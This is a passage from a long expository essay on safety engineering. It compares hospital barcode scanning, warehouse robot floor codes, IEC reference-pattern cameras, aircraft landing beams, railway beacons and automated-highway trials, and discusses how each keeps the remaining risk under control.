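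Fantz, in *Is Code 128 an acceptable bar code standard for patient identification*, writes that verifiers, which grade print quality, are probably the most effective check before a wristband goes to a patient. Neither verifying a code nor rotating it prevents later wear. Fantz would prefer two-dimensional codes, some of which remain readable with up to 30% of their area destroyed, but hospitals would need compatible scanners and software. According to Hawker, makers of laboratory analysers saw no demand for such scanners in 2010 because laboratories printed only one-dimensional barcodes.

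### Errors that leave no record

Misreads are easiest to detect when the number read matches no patient. Colard (2004), in *Overcoming the limitations of barcode technology*, describes such misreads at Saint Luke's Hospital in Kansas City, where 14 of 15,338 bedside glucose tests in one month apparently had a misread barcode. Most misreads there left a result that staff couldn't assign to a patient. Two of the 14 put an apostrophe in the patient number, which stalled the link to the hospital's records. One stall began on a Friday afternoon, and 1,900 results were waiting by Monday morning.

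If the wrong number belongs to another patient, the result goes into that patient's record and looks like any other. Hawker notes that a laboratory might not learn of such an error until a doctor questions an unexpected result. Hospital records are therefore least complete for the errors most likely to cause harm, and Emory's estimate could be too low. Emory did catch the errors it reported before they harmed anyone.

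Records from daily use can reveal causes of error that a planned test would omit, such as a failing printer, which nobody testing Code 128 in a laboratory had a reason to install. But the records can't provide a trustworthy error rate unless a check independent of the scanner, such as a second identification of each patient, shows how many errors went unnoticed.

### What scanning prevents

Without a barcode, someone usually has to type the number. Fantz gives a typing error rate of one in 300 characters, which would make about one in 30 ten-character numbers wrong. Emory's scanners, even with the streaks, got numbers wrong about 2,800 times less often.

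The overall benefit is much smaller. *Effective practices for reducing patient specimen and laboratory testing identification errors*, a review by the US public health agency CDC, combined 17 American studies. For bedside tests, the odds of an identification error were nearly six times as high with manual entry as with barcodes, and for labelled specimens they were 4.4 times as high. Scanning removes typing errors but leaves others, such as a correct label on the wrong tube. Higgins reports that electronic ordering and barcoded labels in Johns Hopkins Hospital's emergency department cut labelling and identification errors from 0.42% of specimens to 0.11%, or about one in 880. That is almost a hundred times Emory's misread rate. The two hospitals counted different things, but misreads are probably a small part of the remaining errors.

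In hospitals that use barcodes to check medicines, a nurse usually scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and a computer compares both with the prescription. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) reports on an academic hospital that was introducing scanning together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched 14,041 doses being given on units with and without the new system, and two clinicians judged which errors could have caused harm.

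| Kind of error | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving medicines, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying out prescriptions | 6.1% | 0% |

The system prevented roughly one potentially harmful error for every 67 doses, if nothing else caused the change. The study was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so other changes on the units may have contributed. The electronic record, not the barcodes, eliminated copying errors. Timing errors fell by 27%, but potentially harmful ones did not change significantly.

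Most errors that remain after scanning involve things that barcodes don't specify. In *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration*, nurses made errors with 13.0% of scanned doses and 19.5% of unscanned ones. Wrong doses were about half as common with scanning, but poor technique was more common, at 7.0% versus 4.9%. All five potentially harmful errors involved unscanned medicines. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of scanning, because forgotten doses counted as errors and nurses usually don't scan doses they forget.

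Newer reviews support a benefit from scanning, but its size remains uncertain. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews. Scanning may reduce errors of patient, medicine, dose and route, but it has little effect on timing errors, and results vary considerably between studies. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where pharmacies often supply single wrapped doses. British wards keep more medicines in their original packs, and patients bring others from home, with barcodes for products the hospital may not stock.

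*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 studies of various measures and found 30% lower odds of an error. Technologies built into nurses' work, including scanning and programmed infusion pumps, did best.

Nurses also get false alarms. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* reports 14 warnings from 243 scanned doses on a British ward. One warning caught a real error, in which a nurse had selected tablets instead of an injection. Most of the others came from barcodes the system couldn't identify, or from prescriptions it couldn't handle automatically, such as half a tablet. Nurses may start to dismiss all warnings if most are needless.

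### Barcodes on doorjambs

The computer can check a patient's barcode against a prescription, but it can't detect whether that barcode is on the patient's wrist. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports that hospital staff had fixed spare copies of patients' barcodes to carts, scanners and doorjambs. Some nurses carried already scanned medicines for several patients on one tray.

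These habits often had a practical cause. If a medicine is in a refrigerator two floors away, a nurse can't take a frail patient along to scan the wristband, so the nurse takes a copy of the barcode. The scanner then checks the medicine against the copy instead of the wristband on the patient. Colard describes an intensive care nurse who stuck a label to the foot of a bed to make scanning easier. The label belonged to a different patient, whose record then received the results, an error that could happen even with a perfectly printed barcode.

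Workarounds can be more common than proper use. In four Dutch hospitals, nurses used at least one workaround for 3,633 of 5,793 observed doses, or 62.7%, according to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), cited by Eze and colleagues. The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the early morning. Many workarounds cause no error, so 62.7% is not a failure rate, but a calculation that assumes nurses scan as instructed would not apply to most of those doses.

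Damaged or missing barcodes also lead staff to work around scanning. *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* reports trouble with codes on clear glass and curved surfaces, and with packages carrying several codes, only some of which worked. On the children's wards in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, spilled liquid medicines made labels illegible. Patient Safety Solutions, a commentary service, recalls seeing a nurse encounter a smudged label when a hospital first used scanning. The nurse copied a clean label from the prescribing system and scanned that instead, so the scan did not check which medicine was in the package.

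Errors can also occur before the medicine reaches the nurse. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory warns that if a pharmacy puts the right label on the wrong medicine, the scanner will accept it. A nurse who trusts the scan may look less carefully at the medicine itself. Mislabelling was the most frequent cause of the barcode-related medication errors reported to one American database in the summer of 2006.

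### Robots that read the floor

Warehouse floor codes are easier to keep in place. Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that Amazon bought in 2012, developed low robots that drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker at the edge of the storage area. The floor has a grid of printed square codes, and a camera under the robot photographs each code as the robot passes over it. The camera has its own lamp and stays at a fixed height, much like a camera on a production line. The number in the code identifies the grid point, and the code's position and angle in the picture show how far the robot is off centre and which way it faces. A second camera points upwards and reads a code on the underside of the shelves.

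Between codes, the robot estimates its movement from its wheels and a rotation sensor. A heading error of 1° moves it 17 mm sideways over one metre, and it corrects this when it reads the next code. If it misses that code, the drift reaches 35 mm by the following one.

The grid also makes misreads easy to catch. A robot that leaves column 12 heading east should next read a code from column 13, so its program can treat any other number as an error and stop the robot. A wristband scanner can make a similar check only if the hospital supplies the codes to expect, for example with Roche's list of patients.

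The two cameras point at the floor and the shelves, and the central software prevents collisions between robots by reserving stretches of floor for each one, but neither the cameras nor the software detects people. Kiva's robots had simple obstacle sensors and bumpers, but a robot carrying several hundred kilograms of shelving can't stop immediately, so the operators fenced off the storage area and kept workers out during normal operation. Robbins wants a similar envelope for driverless cars.

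Workers still have to fetch goods that fall off shelves. At first, Amazon's workers marked the grid squares they planned to enter so that the software would route robots around them. From about 2018, Amazon gave them vests with radio transmitters, which robots detect from a distance and avoid. The vest serves as a marker for the person and, like other markers, works only when it is present, so it doesn't protect someone who isn't wearing one.

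Amazon does not appear to publish how often robots misread floor codes or hit people inside the fence, and its general injury records mostly concern other hazards. In 2020 the investigative outlet Reveal analysed internal records and found that serious injuries from 2016 to 2019 were about 50% more common at Amazon's warehouses with robots than at those without. Reveal attributed the difference to the pace of work, saying robots brought shelves so quickly that managers expected workers to handle up to 400 items an hour instead of about 100. Amazon disputed the analysis. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran later found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. Neither result separates collisions from other injuries, such as back strains at the picking stations, which fencing off the robots does not prevent.

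Newer robots work outside fenced areas. Amazon introduced Proteus in 2022 to move carts through areas where people work, and it uses forward-facing sensors to detect people and obstacles. Many other makers fit their robots with a laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane just above the floor, and the robot slows or stops when anything enters a set zone in front of it. Safety bodies certify some of these scanners for protecting workers.

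This rule doesn't require a definition of a person. Like General Motors' CONSIGHT, which counted anything tall enough as a casting, it uses a broad definition that includes the objects that matter and many that don't. A stray carton will stop the robot, delaying it briefly. The danger comes from objects above the plane, such as the raised forks of a forklift, which can project into the robot's path without touching the beam, just as a shelf edge could fool Polly.

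## What safety standards accept: reference patterns, landing beams and track beacons

The main objection to making machines safe by marking their surroundings is that the danger often comes from something nobody marked, such as a child, a dropped pallet or a stalled car. A robot can read every floor code correctly and still drive into a person. A tag, barcode or painted line gives information only about the thing that carries it, so the absence of a tag is not evidence that a space is empty. A larger Hamming distance between codes makes them harder to confuse, but it doesn't help a machine detect unmarked objects.

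Amazon gave its workers a marker to wear, which protects only the people wearing one. Safety bodies have accepted two other approaches. Designers can mark the background instead of the hazard, so that anything in the way hides the mark. They can also use markers only to guide or locate the machine, and make somebody responsible for keeping its path clear.

### Marking the background

The International Electrotechnical Commission sets requirements for cameras that stop a machine when a worker gets too close. In its specification *Safety of machinery* (TS 61496-4-2, 2022), the camera watches a *passive reference pattern*, a fixed, regular design such as a black and white checkerboard. The program detects anything that blocks the camera's view of part of the pattern, and it needs no information about the object's thickness, shape, surface or location.

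Like the laser scanners on warehouse robots, this method doesn't need a definition of "person". The program is given each square's expected appearance in advance, so it only has to check whether every square is still visible. A crouching worker and a cardboard box both hide squares, and the program doesn't have to tell them apart.

An object could still escape detection by resembling the pattern. A white shirt, for example, barely changes the appearance of the white squares it covers. IEC (2022) therefore requires the smallest detectable object to be large enough compared with the pattern's elements, and gives three times their size as an example. A square patch three squares wide, lying flat on a checkerboard and aligned with it, always covers at least one complete two-by-two block. Two of the block's squares are black and two are white, so a patch of any single colour noticeably changes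 at least two of them.

This argument fails if a worker holds up a spare piece of checkerboard. The IEC tells manufacturers to describe how to fix the pattern permanently. Its example of a further precaution is to keep spare pattern out of workers' easy reach, unlike the wristband copies that nurses scanned from doorjambs.

### Zones and test pieces

The *detection zone* is the space between the camera and the pattern in which the device must detect any object of a stated minimum size, which can be up to 200 mm. Detection may be weaker close to the lens. A *tolerance zone*, where the device can miss an object, may surround the detection zone. The supplier must state the dimensions of all these zones, and the pattern must cover both the detection zone and the tolerance zone.

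Solid test pieces stand in for people. A cylinder represents a finger, hand or wrist. A tapered rod that widens from 50 to 117 mm over a metre represents a leg, and a ball 200 mm across represents the thickness of a body. The supplier must consider at least a black surface that reflects less than 5% of the light, a white one that reflects 80% to 90%, and the reflective material used on safety vests. If another surface is harder to distinguish from the pattern, the supplier must use that too. In an endurance test, the test piece stays for 96 hours in the position where it contrasts least with the pattern.

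Any laboratory can make these test pieces and repeat the tests, which would not be possible if a standard only required detecting "a person". The results apply to workers only if the outline they present to the device is at least as large as the test piece's. A device tested only with a 200 mm ball may miss an arm, so a machine that people can reach into needs a device tested with the arm or hand piece.

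The device must detect objects moving at any speed up to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. If the camera takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the machine takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, a worker moving at that top speed can cover 0.8 metres in that time. IEC also tells users to add the minimum object size to this distance, because an object may be entirely inside the zone before the camera detects it. If the minimum object size is 200 mm, the zone's edge must be at least a metre from the danger, plus the width of any tolerance zone.

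### Light, dirt and the locked state

The device has to light the pattern itself (active illumination), so it does not depend entirely on the room's lamps. Other light can still interfere, so IEC requires the device to keep working normally between 100 and 1,500 lux on the pattern. Outside that range it may stop the machine needlessly, but it must not *fail to danger*, which means leaving the machine running when it should stop.

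Laboratories test the second requirement at 50 and 3,000 lux. They also cast a shadow across the pattern, point lamps at the camera, shine a laser pointer into its lens and, if the design might be sensitive to it, point an identical device at it. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, far brighter than any of these tests, so a device that passed them would still need protection from sunlight coming through an open loading door.

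Poor light made Polly unsafe, but here, if the device works as specified, poor light affects only how often production stops. An engineer can then accept a less reliable environmental constraint, because a violation delays production without injuring anyone.

The same principle applies to the device's own faults. At least two output switches must turn off when something blocks the pattern or the power fails. If ageing parts reduce the camera's ability to detect, the device must identify the fault within five seconds and enter *lock-out*, a state in which the machine can't run until somebody has dealt with it. The outputs must also turn off when the lens is dirty.

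For its requirements on dirt, faded patterns and deliberate interference, IEC asks for an analysis of each design and notes that specific test procedures "will be developed". The committee also recommends independent expert review, and considered the devices unsuitable for safety uses without a high level of confidence. The document covers only the third of four classes of protective equipment and leaves the most demanding class for later work.

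This kind of detection takes up factory floor space and causes lost time. The factory has to install a pattern, keep it clean and visible, and keep stray objects off it, because a dropped glove can stop the machine just as a worker's hand would. That is acceptable around a robot arm, which can wait for someone to remove the glove. It would not work for a car, because there is no way to put a pattern behind every pedestrian and a car cannot brake for every leaf.

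### Landing without seeing the runway

Pilots landing in fog may not see the runway until the last few seconds. An instrument landing system guides them with radio beams, so it needs no camera, unlike the pose estimates from runway markings. *Annex 10* (2018), from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, sets the standard for these beams.

A transmitter called the *localizer* stands beyond the far end of the runway. It sends a radio signal whose strength varies at two rates, 90 and 150 times a second. To a pilot on the approach, the 150 Hz tone is stronger to the right of the runway's centre line and the 90 Hz tone is stronger to the left. The receiver measures each tone's depth, the percentage by which it varies the signal's strength, and calculates

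deviation = (larger depth − smaller depth) / 100

Both depths are 20% on the centre line, so the deviation is zero. The deviation nominally grows by 0.00145 for each metre to either side, measured over the start of the runway. An aircraft 10 metres to the right there receives depths of about 20.7% and 19.3%, a deviation of 0.0145, and its autopilot steers left until the two are equal. A second transmitter does the same for height, marking a descent path that normally slopes at 3°. Its 150 Hz tone is stronger below the path and its 90 Hz tone is stronger above.

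The runway's centre line is now defined as the place where two measured numbers are equal, regardless of the weather or the state of the paint. This definition is correct only if the transmitters are properly adjusted, so monitors on the ground check the signal continuously. For Category III landings, which are those in the lowest visibility, a monitor must take the guidance off the air within two seconds if the localizer's line shifts by more than 6 metres at the start of the runway. An airliner flies about 140 metres in that time. The guidance must also go off the air if the monitor itself fails.

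### Half a chance in a billion

ICAO requires the chance that a Category III localizer sends false guidance to be at most 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ in any one landing, or one in two billion. A dangerous error requires the transmitter to send a wrong signal while the monitor is unable to detect it. For some kinds of equipment, ICAO gives the probability of this as

P = T₁T₂ / (α₁α₂M₁M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the average hours between failures for the transmitter and the monitor, and T₁ and T₂ are the hours between checks. One in α₁ transmitter failures produces a wrong signal, and one in α₂ monitor failures prevents the monitor from detecting a wrong signal. The formula multiplies the chance that the transmitter has failed dangerously since its last check by the chance that the monitor has failed dangerously since its own.

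Suppose both fail every 10,000 hours on average and one failure in ten is dangerous. If both are checked every two hours, P is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, just inside the limit. If they are checked once a day, P is 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, more than a hundred times the limit. The same equipment can pass or fail depending on how often it is checked, which is why the checks are often automatic.

No trial could confirm such a figure, because showing it at 95% confidence would take six billion landings without false guidance, or about 150 years of the world's airline flights. ICAO accepts that engineers can only predict it by "rigorous design analysis". They can do this because they can list and count the part failures in a transmitter and its monitor.

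ICAO also limits how often the signal may disappear. The probability that a Category III localizer loses its guidance in any 15 seconds must be no more than two in a million, equivalent to one outage every 2,000 hours. Losing the signal is far more likely than receiving a false one, which is preferable as long as the crew can climb away and try again.

### Aircraft that bend the beam

The integrity figure covers the equipment, but buildings, vehicles and other aircraft can also reflect the radio signal and bend the line where the two tones are equal. Airports therefore keep traffic out of protected areas around the antennas and the runway. A monitor farther out can detect some of these disturbances, but ICAO warns that it does not give full surveillance of runway traffic and that aircraft on the runway may disturb the signal without affecting the monitor.

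On 3 November 2011 a Boeing 777 was landing automatically at Munich when a smaller jet took off a short distance ahead of it. AeroInside's *Singapore B773 at Munich on Nov 3rd 2011, runway excursion* (2018) reports the German investigators' conclusion that the departing jet disturbed the localizer signal, which pulled the 777 to the left just before it touched down, and that the pilots could not keep it on the runway. Such a disturbance does not require a fault in the transmitter. BFU's *Investigation Report*, from the German accident investigators, records no injuries and no damage except to crops. The causes the investigators listed included the crew's decision to land automatically when conditions on the ground made that unsafe.

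Airports don't protect these areas all the time, because holding aircraft farther from the runway reduces the number that can land and take off. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Operational event involving Boeing 787, 9V-OJC, near Perth Airport, Western Australia* explains the local rules. Controllers protected neither area when the cloud was higher than 600 feet or visibility was more than 2,000 metres. Crews were asked to report automatic landings, but reporting one did not guarantee protection.

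The beam is therefore least dependable in good weather, when the pilots can see the runway and correct the autopilot. This is sensible for crewed aircraft, but an aircraft without a pilot would need the protected areas kept clear in good weather too.

Interference is still a problem. ATSB (2026) reports that, after interference with the height beam at Sydney, an operator dropped its procedure for flying an approach without that beam. Its crews must now abandon the approach instead and notify air traffic control. In an automatic landing, the pilot who is to fly must also take control before the approach begins.

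Even a perfect landing beam cannot detect unmarked objects. On 2 January 2024 a Japan Airlines jet landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport on a runway where a coast guard aircraft was waiting, and five of the six people on the smaller aircraft died. A localizer could not have revealed the waiting aircraft, because its signal only shows where the runway is. Controllers, procedures and separate surveillance equipment have to establish whether the runway is empty.

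### Messages from the track

Trains can't drift sideways, so a railway beacon only has to give a train its position along the track and data such as speed limits. The European version, the Eurobalise, is a flat unit fixed between the rails. A passing train powers it by radio, and it repeatedly sends a coded message, called a telegram, while the train is above it. *SUBSET-036* (2023), from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), defines the format and requires the train to locate each beacon to within one metre.

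A long telegram has 1,023 bits, of which 830 carry data. The encoder replaces each group of ten data bits with an 11-bit word from a list of 1,024. The other half of the 2,048 possible 11-bit words are invalid, so a beacon reader, unlike a product code reader, can reject a telegram because one of its 93 words is invalid.

The encoder also calculates 75 parity bits from the rest of the telegram. Any two valid long telegrams differ in at least 15 bits, compared with 11 for the AprilTag family 36h11. The code also detects any single burst of errors up to 75 bits long. Because the telegram repeats, the reader can start anywhere in it. It takes 1,023 consecutive bits, checks the parity, confirms that the next 77 bits repeat the first 77, finds where the telegram begins and checks every word.

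A distance of 15 isn't enough to prove safety, because if 1% of bits were wrong at random, about one telegram in ten would have 15 or more errors. A random string has a 1 in 2⁷⁵ chance of passing 75 parity checks, so if a reader tried 7,500 starting positions as a train passed, the chance of a random string passing would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. But ERA calls it "simple-minded" to hope that real errors behave like random strings. For example, faulty equipment might read only every second bit, which turns one valid telegram into another string that passes the parity checks, so the encoder has to test for this separately.

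According to ERA, the designers proved that the chance of accepting a corrupt telegram is at most 10⁻¹⁸ each time a train passes a beacon, but the published specification omits the proof. The bound holds only if the reader is at least as strict as the one described, and it covers only corruption. A telegram programmed with the wrong speed limit passes every check, and so does a forged one. *Data Integrity Threats and Countermeasures in Railway Spot Transmission Systems* (2017) proposes a cryptographic remedy for forgery.

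The target for delivering the telegram at all is deliberately a trillion times looser, at about one failure in a million passages, because the train can detect a missing beacon. Earlier beacons can transmit the location of the next one, so the train can brake if necessary when it doesn't find it. Between beacons, the train measures distance from the rotation of its wheels and treats its position as a range. If the error can reach 5 metres plus 5% of the distance travelled, the train must allow for 55 metres either way a kilometre after a beacon. This range is a certified estimate that assumes a limit on wheel slip.

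Beacons also need controlled surroundings, because cables and metal near the track can carry a signal to the wrong place. Installers must keep both outside a protected area. ERA assumes they do in its failure figures for the equipment, and leaves violations to "be considered by other means".

### A proved program and a closed track

Paris metro line 14 opened in 1998 without drivers. Engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method. In this method, they write a mathematical model of what a program must do, refine it in steps into code, and prove that each step preserves the required properties. One such property might be that two trains are never allowed into the same section of track at the same time.

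*Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors* (2023) reports that the work comprised more than 110,000 lines of models, from which the engineers generated 86,000 lines of code. No bugs appeared in tests after the proofs or in operation. In *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2016), David Bonvoisin, a head of safety engineering at the operator RATP, confirms that the software had never needed a change. Such proofs find faults that tests miss. When RATP later applied its own proof tools to other suppliers' software, it found dangerous bugs every time, after the usual validation had finished.

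Both accounts come from organisations that promote the method, but years of daily service are strong evidence that the program did what its designers specified, though not that later versions do. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), from the company behind the B method's main software tool, credits the original approach with the line's continuing safety, but Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* describes moving the line to a newer control system.

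The proof takes the train's position as an input and assumes that the map of the line is correct. RATP therefore has a separate tool to check configuration data against written rules. Bonvoisin considers safety-critical software almost mastered but says this is "by far, not the case" for the whole system. A complete proof of the whole system was still a goal in 2016.

Neither the program nor the beacons detect a person on the rails. On line 14, tunnel walls and full-height platform doors keep people away from the trains. The doors open only when a train has stopped in the right place, which is one reason the train's position must be measured accurately. *Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors* describes a proved controller for such doors, whose guarantee holds as long as none of its components fails.

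Lyon's driverless line D has no platform doors. Infrared beams cross the track in its stations, and trains stop if something breaks a beam. Like the reference pattern, the beams detect people without a definition of what a person is, so an umbrella can also stop a train.

A barrier can create hazards of its own. In January 2022 a passenger on Shanghai's driverless line 15 died after being caught at a platform door. A main line has no such barrier for most of its length, and trains that read every beacon correctly still hit cars at level crossings. Its beacons may be as good as a metro's, but there is much less assurance that the track ahead is clear.

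### Where the remaining risk goes

| | Camera and pattern | Landing beam | Beacons on a driverless metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine must establish | Whether something hides the pattern | Deviation from the approach path | Position along the track |
| Evidence of correctness | Design analysis and tests with standard objects | Failure analysis: false guidance in at most one landing in two billion | For Eurobalises, a coding proof: at most one corrupt message accepted in 10¹⁸ passages |
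| What people must keep away | Objects that would block the pattern needlessly | Aircraft and vehicles in the protected areas, and anything on the runway | People and objects on the track, and metal or cables near beacons |
| Who maintains it | The factory | The airport, its navigation service and controllers | The metro operator |
| When the check fails | The machine stops | The beam goes off and the crew climbs away | The train brakes |

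The numbers in the table measure different things. A beacon's 10⁻¹⁸ covers bits damaged on the way to the train, while the landing beam's figure includes failures of the transmitter and monitor. Neither includes the chance that somebody leaves a vehicle in the wrong place. The camera has the weakest evidence of correctness, with no overall probability, but it is the only one of the three that responds to an unmarked person.

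All three also depend on having a safe action to take when a signal is doubtful. A press can stop, a train can brake, and an aircraft crew can climb away if it has fuel and a clear path. Designers can therefore make false acceptance extremely rare by tolerating many more missed signals. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has no equally safe option, because stopping there creates a new hazard.

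### Learned vision for the same functions

A learned detector could recognise people without a checkerboard, find a runway without a landing beam, or look for obstacles ahead of a train. Regulators have begun to accommodate such systems, mostly by adding requirements for how developers build and supervise them rather than by finding a way to specify the images.

The reference-pattern specification for machinery excludes "complex classification or differentiation" of detected objects, so it doesn't cover a detector that stops only for people. IEC says the text will stay unchanged until 2027. The specification also requires an analysis of the criteria the software uses to detect a test piece. This is much easier to provide for a comparison with a known pattern than for a neural network with millions of fitted weights, although the specification doesn't ban neural networks by name.

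The European Union's machinery regulation, adopted in 2023 to apply from January 2027, instead requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Makers of some other safety components can assess their own products if they follow an official standard. The wording leaves unclear whether the requirement covers a network whose weights no longer change after training. Independent assessment can improve the evidence, but it can't supply the missing specification.

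In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a neural network for finding runways. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy machine learning for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and monitor the system in use. The defined conditions resemble Horswill's habitat. EASA's demands are reasonable, but they are harder to check than a localizer's two tones, because no exact boundary defines which images of runways are representative.

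Engineers also couldn't show that a learned runway finder meets ICAO's integrity figure the way they do for a localizer. Its dangerous errors don't come mainly from parts that break at known rates, so the formula for transmitters and monitors doesn't apply, and six billion test landings are impractical. It could more realistically serve as a second source that warns the crew when its estimate differs from the beam's. At Munich, even a rough visual estimate might have shown that the aircraft was drifting off the centre line, and a false alarm would have meant flying one more approach.

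Railways face the same difficulty with obstacle detection. Their European software standard highly recommends formal methods for the most critical functions. Engineers can prove that a program brakes whenever a detector reports an obstacle, but not that the detector reports every obstacle. The German research project safe.trAIn, which ran until 2024, worked on how to argue that learned obstacle detection is safe enough for driverless regional trains. On an open line, such a detector would have to replace physical barriers. On a metro with platform doors, it would be extra protection, and its misses would matter only when something had already got past the barrier.

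## Dedicated lanes and roadside signals: trials on public roads

A metro operator controls its trains, tunnels and platform doors, whereas a road authority controls the pavement and traffic lights but has to admit almost any vehicle and can't put doors along the kerb. In August 1997, American engineers tested how a road could help cars, using a stretch where they controlled both the road and the vehicles for four days.

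### Magnets under the lane

The trial ran on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15 in San Diego, with concrete barriers between them and the other traffic. Magnets lay four feet apart under the middle of the lane. According to California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, a brochure from the University of California programme that designed the system, eight Buicks followed the magnets at up to full highway speed with less than three inches of steering error.

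Chan and Tan (2003), in *Evaluation of Magnetic Markers as a Position Reference System*, explain how sensors can locate a car relative to magnets beneath it. Each magnet is an upright cylinder about 10 cm long, and sensors under the car's bumpers measure its field in three directions. Directly above the magnet, the field is vertical. To one side, the vertical part weakens and a sideways part appears, whose sign shows which side the sensor is on. With the sensor 27 cm above a test magnet, the vertical part peaked at about 750 milligauss, and the sideways part peaked at about 300 milligauss roughly 15 cm from the centre.

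Those measurements are close to the field of an ideal bar magnet. If the sensor passes at a height z above the magnet's centre and a distance x to the side, then

vertical part / sideways part = (2z² − x²) / (3xz)

If the height z is 32 cm and the sensor measures 350 milligauss vertically and 300 sideways, the ratio is 7/6 and the offset x is 16 cm. But the height changes whenever the car bounces, so PATH preferred to use the two strengths separately. Its program waits for the peak that occurs as the car passes the magnet, then looks up the two strengths in a table that engineers have measured in advance. Each combination of height and offset has its own pair of strengths.

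The program first has to subtract the Earth's magnetic field. In San Diego, the vertical part of that field is about 400 milligauss, stronger than the magnet's in this example. Without the subtraction, 350 milligauss could become 750, and the calculated offset would shrink from 16 cm to 8 cm. One method estimates the Earth's field from readings between magnets. Steel in bridges also distorts the field, so PATH installed stronger magnets there.

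The magnets mark the lane as paint does, but rain, snow and darkness don't hide them. Installers can place each magnet with either pole up, so a row can also encode a milepost or the shape of the next bend. At 65 mph, a car reads about 24 magnets a second, each storing one bit.

The Buicks drove 6.5 metres apart, a gap that a car at 65 mph covers in less than a quarter of a second. Using radar and radio messages received 50 times a second, they kept the gap constant to within 10 cm at a steady speed. PATH calculated that such platoons could raise a lane's capacity from about 2,000 vehicles an hour to 4,300. But if a steering or braking motor failed, the driver had to step in. The lanes had no entrances or exits along the way, and the runs lasted only a few days, too short to show how often a system fails over years of use.

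### Why the programme ended

The US transport department withdrew its money within months. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) attributes this to a shortage of research funds and a shift towards products that could reach drivers sooner, such as collision warnings. The review committee agreed with the decision. It thought seven years was too short to choose a design for a national system, and that the consortium running the programme could not both promote automated highways and judge them objectively. Cheon's *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)* (2003) adds that the partners never agreed on what the future highway should be or how to introduce it.

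The magnets were cheap. Chan and Tan's illustrative budget for one mile lists $1,341 for magnets and $10,000 for installing them. Reserving the lane would have been the bigger problem. Closing a busy lane to ordinary cars removes room for 2,000 vehicles an hour, and at first there would be hardly any automated cars to use it. Drivers also have little reason to buy a car with magnetic sensors before such lanes exist.

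*Automated Highways and the Free Agent Demonstration* records that the San Diego event also included cars that followed the road with cameras. These cars could use any painted road straight away, without the drilled holes that magnet-guided cars needed.

### A truck lane in Japan

Japan is testing a cheaper alternative to a full-time dedicated lane. Since 3 March 2025, automated trucks have had priority in the left lane of the Shin-Tomei expressway between two service areas in Shizuoka from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weekdays, according to *新東名高速道路における自動運転トラックの実証実験を開始* (2025), an announcement by the transport ministry, MLIT. Other vehicles may still use the lane. In *自動運転車優先レーンを設定します* (2024), METI only asks their drivers not to get in the way when a test truck approaches.

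Merging is the hardest part of motorway driving for a long truck, so the roadside equipment mainly supports merging. METI's *新東名高速道路における自動運転トラック実証実験* (2024) describes a roadside laser scanner that measures the position and speed of vehicles on the main carriageway. It sends the measurements by radio to a truck on the slip road, which adjusts its speed to reach a gap. When a truck is already on the main carriageway, infrared sensors detect cars about to join and warn the truck. Display boards tell human drivers about the truck. The truck also receives radio warnings of roadworks, crashes and fallen objects beyond the range of its own sensors.

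The roadside scanner still has to detect unmarked vehicles, but it does so from a post that has the same view of the road every night. That makes it easier to write a rule such as "anything that isn't the empty road", as factory engineers do with a backlight.

In 2026 the scheme is still a trial. The ministry's first radio tests checked whether trucks received the information correctly, not whether they could rely on it. Vietnam Investment Review's *TIER IV tests autonomous semi-trailer with Yamato and Mitsubishi Fuso* describes four runs between Tokyo and Osaka in February 2026. The truck used automation for about 100 km of the 500 km route, at Level 2+, which requires a driver to supervise. Isuzu, Japan's largest maker of commercial vehicles, aims to introduce Level 4 trucks, which need no supervision under set conditions, in fiscal 2027, according to News On Japan's *Isuzu Begins Full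 Development of Second-Generation AI Truck*.

### Michigan's corridor and China's cities

Michigan began with a lane on three miles of Interstate 94. Michigan Public (2024) reports that a private company, Cavnue, paid to design and build the pilot and put up poles with cameras, radar and radios. All vehicles except large trucks could use the lane, and flexible posts separated it from the next lane only during off-peak tests. MDOT, the state's transport department, expected the pilot to end in December 2025.

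The full corridor would run for about 39 miles between Ann Arbor and Detroit. Cavnue and the state agreed on commercial terms in December 2024, and the federal environmental review finished in April 2025, according to the Federal Permitting Dashboard. Yet MDOT's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project* still describes the department as "evaluating the opportunity". The lane would at first be open to cars with and without radios, and might exclude those without once enough people owned connected vehicles. This postpones the political difficulty that the 1997 programme faced, but the lane would not be a controlled environment until those cars were excluded.

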